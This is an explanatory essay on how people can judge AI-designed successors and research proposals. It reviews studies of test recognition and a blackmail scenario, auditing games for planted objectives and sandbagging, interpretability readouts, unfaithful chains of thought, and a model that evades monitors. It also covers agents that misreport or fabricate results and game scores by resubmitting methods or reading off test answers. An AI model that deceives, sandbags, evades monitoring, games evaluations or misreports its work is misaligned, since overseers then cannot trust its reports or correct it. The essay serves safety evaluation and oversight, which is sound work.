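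A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour.

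*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, found a larger effect when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The model had access to an invented company's email, which showed that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it said the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the parts of its internal state associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

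No failures in 180 independent runs would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate. The failure rate after the intervention was more than four times that bound. The bound could still be correct for a model that recognises the test, but the approver wants to know how often the model fails when it believes the situation is real.

The 7% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in a real office, because the scenario was extreme and suppressing a concept like "fake" could affect the model's judgment in other ways. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Knecht and others' finding may be compatible with this one, since a model's stated reasoning can be a poor guide to what it has recognised.

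Suppose the successor recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 then provide evidence about its behaviour when it thinks a task is real, so the earlier bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. The testers also wouldn't know which 300 those were.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Developers with access to a model's internals can also try to make it behave as if it were in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Hua and others, who succeeded in this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test.

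### Searching for a planted objective

When auditors find no hidden aim in a real model, nobody knows whether they missed one. Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting an objective and asking teams to find it. They trained a model to believe that the reward models that score answers during training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The study tested whether teams could discover this by querying the model alone, or by examining its internals as well.

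*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. But people who have learned the answer can't play again, so it is hard to find out which tools helped.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. An approver should therefore ask whether the auditors had both or could only chat with the model. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so success rates may be lower on other models.

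Sheshadri and colleagues then tested an auditing agent on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hard-coding the expected answers to impossible programming tests. They had also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read internal states helped less, unlike in Anthropic's earlier result. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. On these models, success averaged 22.2% across tools, and nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone.

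The hard-coding model is the closest to the coding grader example. One tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents saw these features but asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hard-coded tests. A better tool would not have helped much unless someone had thought of the right hypothesis.

Auditors also have to recognize when a model is sound. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

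After 160 person-hours in which they could not train the models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. A company that approved only the unflagged model would have approved a sandbagger and rejected all three harmless models.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it had been there. An approver who mainly needs to know how capable the successor is could settle for removal. Taylor and colleagues caution that a game with so few models gives no statistical guarantees, and that models trained with passwords may be easier to restore than models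 that sandbag for reasons of their own.

Auditors have done much better against models that misbehave openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

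The human found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An approver who has an hour could do the same, and would probably learn more from the twenty worst transcripts than from the average score.

### Reading the model's internal states

If a model's output can hide its aims, its internal states may still reveal them. Each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers, *h*, for every token it reads or writes. The July 2026 paper introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for turning these numbers into words. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, then average over a thousand texts:

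*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ].

Multiplying *h*ℓ by *J*ℓ and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words that this internal state tends to make the model output now or later, though the model may not output any of them. The averaging helps separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in one particular sentence.

The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When the researchers suppressed these representations, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text but did badly at problems that required several silent steps of reasoning. So the word lists are connected to at least some of the model's thinking, and are not only guesses about its next word.

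Some of the results are relevant to approving a coding grader. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" ranked high while it typed the false values. The researchers also examined a model that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues had trained in environments where it learned to cheat. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high as this model began to answer ordinary coding requests, but were essentially absent in a comparison model without that training. The signal grew during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and safety training reduced it without removing it. A company could run the same comparison between a new model and its predecessor.

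The lens also picked up "reward" and "bias" in the model from Marks and colleagues' game, even on questions like a simple multiplication problem, but never in the comparison model. However, the researchers already knew the planted objective and checked whether these two words were among the top 25. Most of the other words were ordinary for a chatbot, such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know the objective might have missed the two that mattered.

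The method has other limits:

- It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a more complicated plan may not show up clearly.
- Some of the word lists make no sense to the researchers.
- The workspace accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the internal states, and a well-practised habit may not pass through it at all.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim that monitoring verbalizable representations is enough. If a word like "fraud" appears in the readout at the start of an ordinary coding answer, an approver has good reason to delay approval and investigate. The absence of such words is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

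Training can also change the lists. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted it. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent in the lists even without an interruption, and the model's dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In this case the behaviour improved along with the words. But if a developer trained a model specifically to produce reassuring lists, the lists might stop being useful evidence, so the approver should ask whether anyone has done this.

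### Can a successor inherit alignment?

All of this takes time, and a company may finish a new model every month or two. If people have already audited the model that designed the new one, an approver may be tempted to count its good record as evidence about the new model too.

The designer's alignment is some evidence of its successor's. An aligned designer would try to make its successor aligned and would report any problems it noticed. It may also be good at aligning models. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the AI-designed fixes that carried over to larger models covered ten kinds of failure and largely preserved the models' general abilities. A successor also shares much of its training with earlier models, so a small change to a well-behaved model will usually produce another well-behaved model.

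But an AI designer with good intentions could still produce a model that misbehaves. Human developers have trained models that misbehaved in ways they neither wanted nor predicted, as emergent misalignment showed. Anthropic did not test whether its automated researchers' improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that would use the new coding grader. Subliminal learning can also pass bad traits to a successor through data that looks harmless.

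The argument is also partly circular. To trust the designer's work, the approver has to believe that the designer has no hidden aim, which is the claim with the weakest evidence. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model helping with development could deliberately insert bugs or design flawed experiments, making the next generation less safe. If the designer did have a hidden aim, an approver who relied on its good record would scrutinize the successor too little.

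Even if each model is likely to produce an aligned successor, the chance of at least one failure grows over many generations. Suppose each aligned model has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, and nobody checks for failures or repairs them. After ten generations, the chance that every model in the line was aligned is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a new model every two months, ten generations would take 20 months.

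The approver should therefore ask for new evidence about each successor, but the amount can depend on the change. A faster kernel needs little more than a check that its outputs match the old one's. A new grader needs tests for cheating, a search of the training data and a comparison of internal states. The company can reuse its old tests and its list of known weaknesses, with the predecessor's results as a baseline. But if the successor recognises those tests as tests more often than its predecessor did, the same score is weaker evidence that it will behave well in use.

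## Do AI-written justifications give the real reasons for a design?

Suppose the AI agent's justification for the new coding grader is that it catches more faulty solutions than the old one, which raised a small model's benchmark score from 70% to 76%. This justification can fail in three ways:

- The stated reason did not cause the choice. The agent may have picked this grader because it was quick to write, and come up with the explanation afterwards.
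- The stated reason is false about the world. The score may have risen because the new practice tasks resemble the benchmark.
- The reported results are wrong. The 76% may belong to a different run, or to no run at all.

Any of these can happen without the others. An agent can sincerely give a false explanation, or give a true one that did not influence its choice.

Wrong results do the most damage, because an approver who can't trust the numbers has little else to judge by. A false explanation matters when the approver relies on it to expect the same gain elsewhere. If the stated reason is true but didn't cause the choice, the design may still be good. Human researchers also follow hunches and find the argument later. But the difference matters if the approver would have objected to the real reason, such as a hidden aim.

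### Does the reasoning mention what influenced it?

Most frontier models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines reasoning as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers look for signs that the written reasoning doesn't match it.

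In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this significantly shifted the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention the added text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined the same question in models trained to reason at length. In tests with planted hints, some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although they were using the hint to answer.

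A company could test its own design agent the same way, by adding to some briefs a remark that a senior researcher favours one design. Suppose the agent chooses that design for 30 of 100 briefs without the remark and 80 of 100 with it. The remark then changed about 50 choices. If only 10 justifications mention the remark, the agent disclosed its influence on at most a fifth of those choices.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer. In an early study of one family of models, faithfulness by this measure rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether that pattern holds for other families. A large model may also already know the answer to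 an easy question, so results on easy questions are weak evidence about its reasoning on a hard design problem.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model may answer yes to two questions when the two answers contradict each other, and construct a different argument for each. Reasoning models do better than other models on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

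*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the hint tests by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since no explanation lists every influence. But an approver needs to know about any influence that would have changed their decision, and an incomplete explanation can omit such an influence.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

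The company can also look for signs of misbehaviour in the agent's chain of thought from when it designed the grader. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete for this to work, but it has to contain the evidence of misbehaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that calls this property monitorability and shows that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

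Reading the record can help. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which agents reported only their best runs and barely disclosed it. The agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this.

OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has made this harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop that the model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls a "substantial decrease". Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

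These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra does this without being told to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if some of those flags came from reading the chain of thought, Astra could have fewer partly because its reasoning is harder to read.

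The reasoning of later models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts it interviewed worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, one of which is that the model cannot do complex reasoning without a written chain of thought.

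Outside reviewers may have even less to read. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries of the reasoning. An approver should find out whether the reviewers saw the original reasoning and how monitorable the model was in tests, since a clean chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence than one from Sol.

### Reports that don't match the work

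People who monitor the reasoning still need to check the results, because automated research systems often report results wrongly. In 2025, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two such systems on a dataset in which the researchers had secretly made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. A score above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest that a system had peeked at the test data. Neither system had, but both sometimes tested on part of the dataset or on data they had made up, and some of the resulting papers didn't disclose this. The reason recorded in one log for not testing on the full dataset was faster prototyping.

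An AI auditor that saw only the papers identified flawed work with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in 117 computer science papers written by three agents. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. When people compared the papers with the code and results, they found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some agents planned ablations, which test whether a component matters by removing it, but never ran them.

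Newer models are better at describing their own work accurately but are still unreliable. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, with research directions and standards set by the original scientists. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't completed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

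The exact failure rate depends on the judge, which was Astra itself. A single violation was enough to fail a paper. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as Astra had but ranked the developers in the same order.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. In their data, searching the files for a reported value accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. For the coding grader, an approver who finds "76%" in a log still needs to know which model, grader and test set produced it.

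One program checks whether the text around a number points to the right source. It certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and 78 of those 85 were traceable. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also traceable, so a person has to check them before treating them as false.

Some errors arise without intent to deceive. *Beyond the Text* (2026) notes that agents keep revising the paper, the code and the settings, which can become inconsistent with one another. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then used that program's list to check its own work, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

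Pressure to finish a task makes models more likely to hide that they made up data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and found outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings, then wrote a maintenance schedule. When the researchers removed the explicit pressure to complete the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data just as often, but they usually admitted it. A company that wants honest proposals should therefore tell its agents that "this design didn't work" is an acceptable result.

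*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of all the code and model calls from two agent-run projects found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to show how common accurate reporting is, but they show that misreporting isn't inevitable.

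### Correct results with a wrong explanation

An explanation can be wrong even when every number is right. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked AI agents whether the arrival times of light at a detector could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, in a physics simulation. In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with Gemini models, the agent reached a result that held where the agent had tested it, but its own data contradicted the explanation it gave for that result.

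Muons produce a sharper initial burst of light than electrons, but three of the Claude agents concluded the opposite. They measured how much of the light from each event arrived in the first fifth or quarter of that event's duration. At 10 metres, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The measure mostly reflected the greater amount of light in electron events, which made a few late arrivals likely to stretch their duration. In a fixed window of one nanosecond, muons produced 37% of their light and electrons 17%. At 25 metres, where the amounts of light were similar, both particles scored 51% on the agents' measure, which no longer distinguished them.

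An approver who saw only the 10-metre results would have had a correct number but no warning of where it would fail. The sample is small, Eulig coded the runs alone, and newer models now exist. But the data are public, so anyone can check the contradictions.

Human researchers also get explanations wrong. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which made neural networks much faster to train. For each value *y* that a layer produces, the method subtracts the average μ over the current batch of training examples, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a scale γ and shift β that the network learns:

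*y* → γ(*y* − μ)/σ + β.

*Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift* argued that each layer is hard to train because the layers before it keep changing its inputs, and that normalisation reduces this problem, which it called internal covariate shift. The explanation became widely accepted.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation works by keeping layers' inputs stable. They added random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and spread that changed at every step, which made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. If stable inputs explained the method's success, it should have stopped helping. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise, and better than the unnormalised network.

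They also measured how much each layer's gradient, the direction in which training would adjust its weights, changed when the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalisation often increased this change, which is a form of covariate shift. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, so training can safely take larger steps. Other kinds of normalisation worked about as well, even though they made the inputs' distributions shift more.

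Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalisation to reduce covariate shift, so their explanation that it works this way was presumably faithful. The explanation was also apparently false, but rejecting the method for that reason would have been a mistake. An approver can therefore accept a change with a doubtful rationale if direct tests show that it works in the conditions where people will use it.

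The false explanation would still have misled anyone who used it to choose between methods. They might have rejected alternatives that also worked but made layer inputs less stable. By 2018, thousands of researchers had used batch normalisation and could see whether their networks trained well, whereas someone approving a new grader may have the results of only one small trial.

A wrong rationale is also more dangerous when it concerns alignment. Suppose the agent writes that the grader won't teach the model to cheat because the model never sees the tests. If this is false, the benchmark score may rise anyway, and the approver would be relying on the explanation for something the score can't show. Whether they must understand it themselves is a separate question (see "How much must the approver understand?").

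### Testing the reason for the new grader

An approver can test a rationale without deciding whether the AI that wrote it is honest. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using research agents to try to falsify hypotheses, because a fluent explanation does not show that a hypothesis is true. For the coding grader, someone other than the proposing agent should choose the experiments that test the rationale.

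Suppose the new grader comes with extra checks, new practice tasks and a small reward for tidy formatting, and the agent attributes the six-point gain to the extra checks. The team could test this by removing the checks and keeping everything else. It could also test a new prediction based on the agent's explanation. If the checks work by catching faulty code, they should help most on tasks where the old grader missed a lot of it. The team would train small models with the old and new graders on those tasks, then do the same with tasks where the old grader already caught nearly all the faulty code.

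| What really caused the gain | Extra checks removed | Leaky tasks, new grader vs old | Other tasks, new grader vs old |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checks catch faulty code | No gain | Clear gain | Little or no gain |
| The new tasks resemble the benchmark | Gain remains | No gain | No gain |
| The benchmark rewards tidy formatting | Gain remains | Clear gain | Similar gain |

Before the runs, the approver writes down that the agent's explanation predicts a gain of at least 4 points on the leaky tasks and at most 1 on the others. Suppose the gain is 5 points on both groups. The new grader raises the score, but the agent's explanation is wrong or badly incomplete, and formatting explains the results better. The approver could approve the grader only for the setting tested, or ask for a trial on a benchmark where formatting doesn't matter.

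If each comparison uses 1,000 fresh problems and the two models' results differ on 10% of them, each gain has a standard error of about 1 point. The difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the predicted gap of 3 points would be just over two standard errors. Training runs also vary by chance, so the team should repeat each one several times.

Removing a component can have side effects that make the result hard to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by keeping batch normalisation and disrupting only the stability that supposedly made it work. The team could similarly keep the extra checks but make them reject the same share of solutions at random. If the score still rises by 6 points, catching faulty code can't be the reason.

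Eulig proposes a similar check for scientific claims, using the explanation to predict the result in a condition that the agent didn't use to support it. This check and a recomputation that requires knowing the right measure in advance together flagged all seven of the bad explanations he found, though he designed both checks after finding them. He stresses that passing the prediction check can't prove an explanation right, because a wrong one may lead to the same prediction.

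Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation when the predicted result would be unlikely if the explanation were false. Suppose the approver starts out 50% confident in the explanation, and the predicted result has a 90% chance of appearing if the explanation is true. If the result would appear only 30% of the time when the explanation is false, seeing it raises their confidence to 75%. But a prediction such as "the score will go up again" is likely to come true even if the explanation is false. If the chance of that is 80%, seeing the result raises their confidence only to about 53%.

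The approver can also ask which alternatives the agent rejected, and have someone rerun one from the recorded settings. If the agent reported that a simpler grader scored 69% and the rerun gives 75%, the case for the more complicated design is much weaker. The approver should choose the alternative at random, after the agent has submitted the full list. If three of ten reported comparisons are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, a single rerun has a 30% chance of finding a problem, and three reruns have about a 71% chance.

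## Is checking AI-proposed research easier than producing it?

Testing the agent's explanation for the new grader takes several training runs, and the agent could submit a dozen more proposals before those runs finish. Human approval can keep up with AI-designed research only if checking a proposal takes much less work than producing it, as many AI researchers think it does.

### Why checking might be easier

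Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take much longer. A problem with 50 yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations to search, but the checker looks only at the proposed one. Most computer scientists believe some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

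Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas, including research, sports, consumer products and most jobs. He concluded that people could let AI systems produce most alignment research and spend their own time evaluating it. In his view, the systems wouldn't have to be fully aligned, because people would discard any work they couldn't evaluate rigorously. He was less sure how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for example when a reviewer has to judge code without running it.

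Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, pointed out that the gap between the effort of solving a problem and checking its solution varies by task. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but testing it takes years. Checking is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked.

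Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, because developers can train on the results of the checks. If he is right, AI systems will first get good at the research that is easiest for people to check. An approver should then be careful about treating a good record on that research as evidence of how well the systems do research that is harder to check.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's side

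The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the comparison with NP proves little about other problems, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, for instance, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops.

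Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes that verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. A reply to Wentworth's post defends the same position with everyday examples, such as reviewing papers and catching fraud. It adds that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it's unclear whether a submitted program will stop, the checker can send it back and ask for one that clearly will.

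If the coding grader is too complicated for the approver to follow, they can ask for a simpler one, even if it scores slightly lower. But they must know enough to notice that they haven't understood the original.

Wentworth answered that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The difficulty is clearer in logical notation. Let F(*x*) mean that answer *x* cheats and the grader rewards it. Someone who says the grader has a flaw is claiming

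∃*x* F(*x*),

and can prove it with one example. Someone who says it has no such flaw is claiming

∀*x* ¬F(*x*),

which is about every answer a model could ever give.

Christiano's side replies that people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once someone points it out, and that AI systems could point flaws out (see "Does AI assistance make human evaluators more accurate?"). But as another commenter objected, the approver must still decide what to conclude when no one reports a flaw. The lack of a report is good evidence that the research is sound only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

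Wentworth later described the disagreement in terms of what the checker knows. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that if he researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he would have paid to avoid, but hadn't noticed because he didn't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same problem. Similarly, an approver might test the grader for speed, accuracy and known cheats, then approve it without noticing that it rewards code for silently discarding malformed input, because they never thought to test that kind of input.

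I think both sides can be right, because checking can be easier than producing and still take more time than the approver has. Suppose a method takes 1,000 hours to develop and 100 hours to check properly. Delegating the development saves a lot of work, but an approver with two hours will still miss most of what a proper check would find.

### Which proposals have a trusted measure?

Checking is cheap when there is a quick measure that people have good reason to trust and that the proposer can't alter. Machine-learning proposals differ greatly in this respect:

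| Proposal | Quick check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code for multiplying matrices | Time it and compare its outputs with the old code's | Unusual inputs that nobody compared |
| A lower loss for the same compute | Measure the loss on fresh text | Whether the gain holds in a larger model |
| Training that reduces flattery | Run several flattery benchmarks | Flattery in other situations, and damage to other behaviour |
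| Training that prevents hidden aims | None that people have good reason to trust | Nearly everything |
| A finding that some approach can't work | Rerun the experiments | Whether the experiments justify the conclusion |

Christiano's view fits the first two rows well, and Wentworth's fits the last two. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* likewise observes that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. One proposal can contain both kinds of claim. The coding grader's benchmark gain is fairly easy to check, but its effect on the successor's honesty is not, so the approver should ask for separate evidence for each.

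### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers concern problems where success can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August study whose fixes carried over to larger models. For each of ten failures, such as flattery and deception, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

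If the model scored *B* on a benchmark before training and *S* afterwards, with a maximum of 1, the method had closed this share of the gap:

(*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 53%, but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by ignoring a benchmark.

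Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method had the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

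Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Humans contributed more through testing. They validated the benchmarks, kept one hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that damaged general abilities. An AI monitor also had to approve each method's code before it ran. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise.

Checking each method was cheap partly because the researchers had prepared the tests in advance. If preparation takes *F* hours and each check takes another *v* hours, the cost per proposal for *n* proposals is

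*F*/*n* + *v*.

Five hundred hours of preparation averages 20 minutes per proposal if it serves 1,500 proposals, but 100 hours per proposal if it serves only five. A company can spread the time spent building a flattery benchmark over years of work, but not the time spent building a test that fits only one unusual proposal.

Even with good tests, the agents sometimes tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that another model or a person would have noticed.

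The agents in Anthropic's April experiment, which used a weak model to teach a stronger one, also found ways to score well without doing the intended task. On maths tasks, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and skipped the weak model. On a coding task, another ran the code against tests and read off the result it was supposed to predict. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

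Even the legitimate methods didn't always work on other models and tasks. The best method failed on Claude Sonnet 4, and the second-best recovered 75% of the possible gain on maths but made coding worse. Nobody could have predicted the second-best method's results from its score on the original chat tasks, so someone had to test it in new settings.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. The search took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Anthropic expects that evaluating experiments, rather than thinking of them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, Leike's plan would produce more promising methods than people could properly check.

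### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tested agents on research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data differs from what a model expects. An agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use on each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

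The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tested a few signals inside the model and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would not have exposed the problem, because the experiments could all be correct without supporting the conclusion.

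Nguyen was unusually well placed to see this because he had worked on the same question. Most approvers won't have already done the proposed research, and if they had, they would have little reason to delegate it.

The agents also had AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the human reviewers' objections, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents gave all the objections similar weight, and added caveats to their papers when they should have reconsidered the design. This supports Wentworth's point that a checker has to know what matters, which here meant telling fatal flaws from minor ones.

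Kirgis and colleagues think the AI reviews may show that AI systems can judge research better than they can produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

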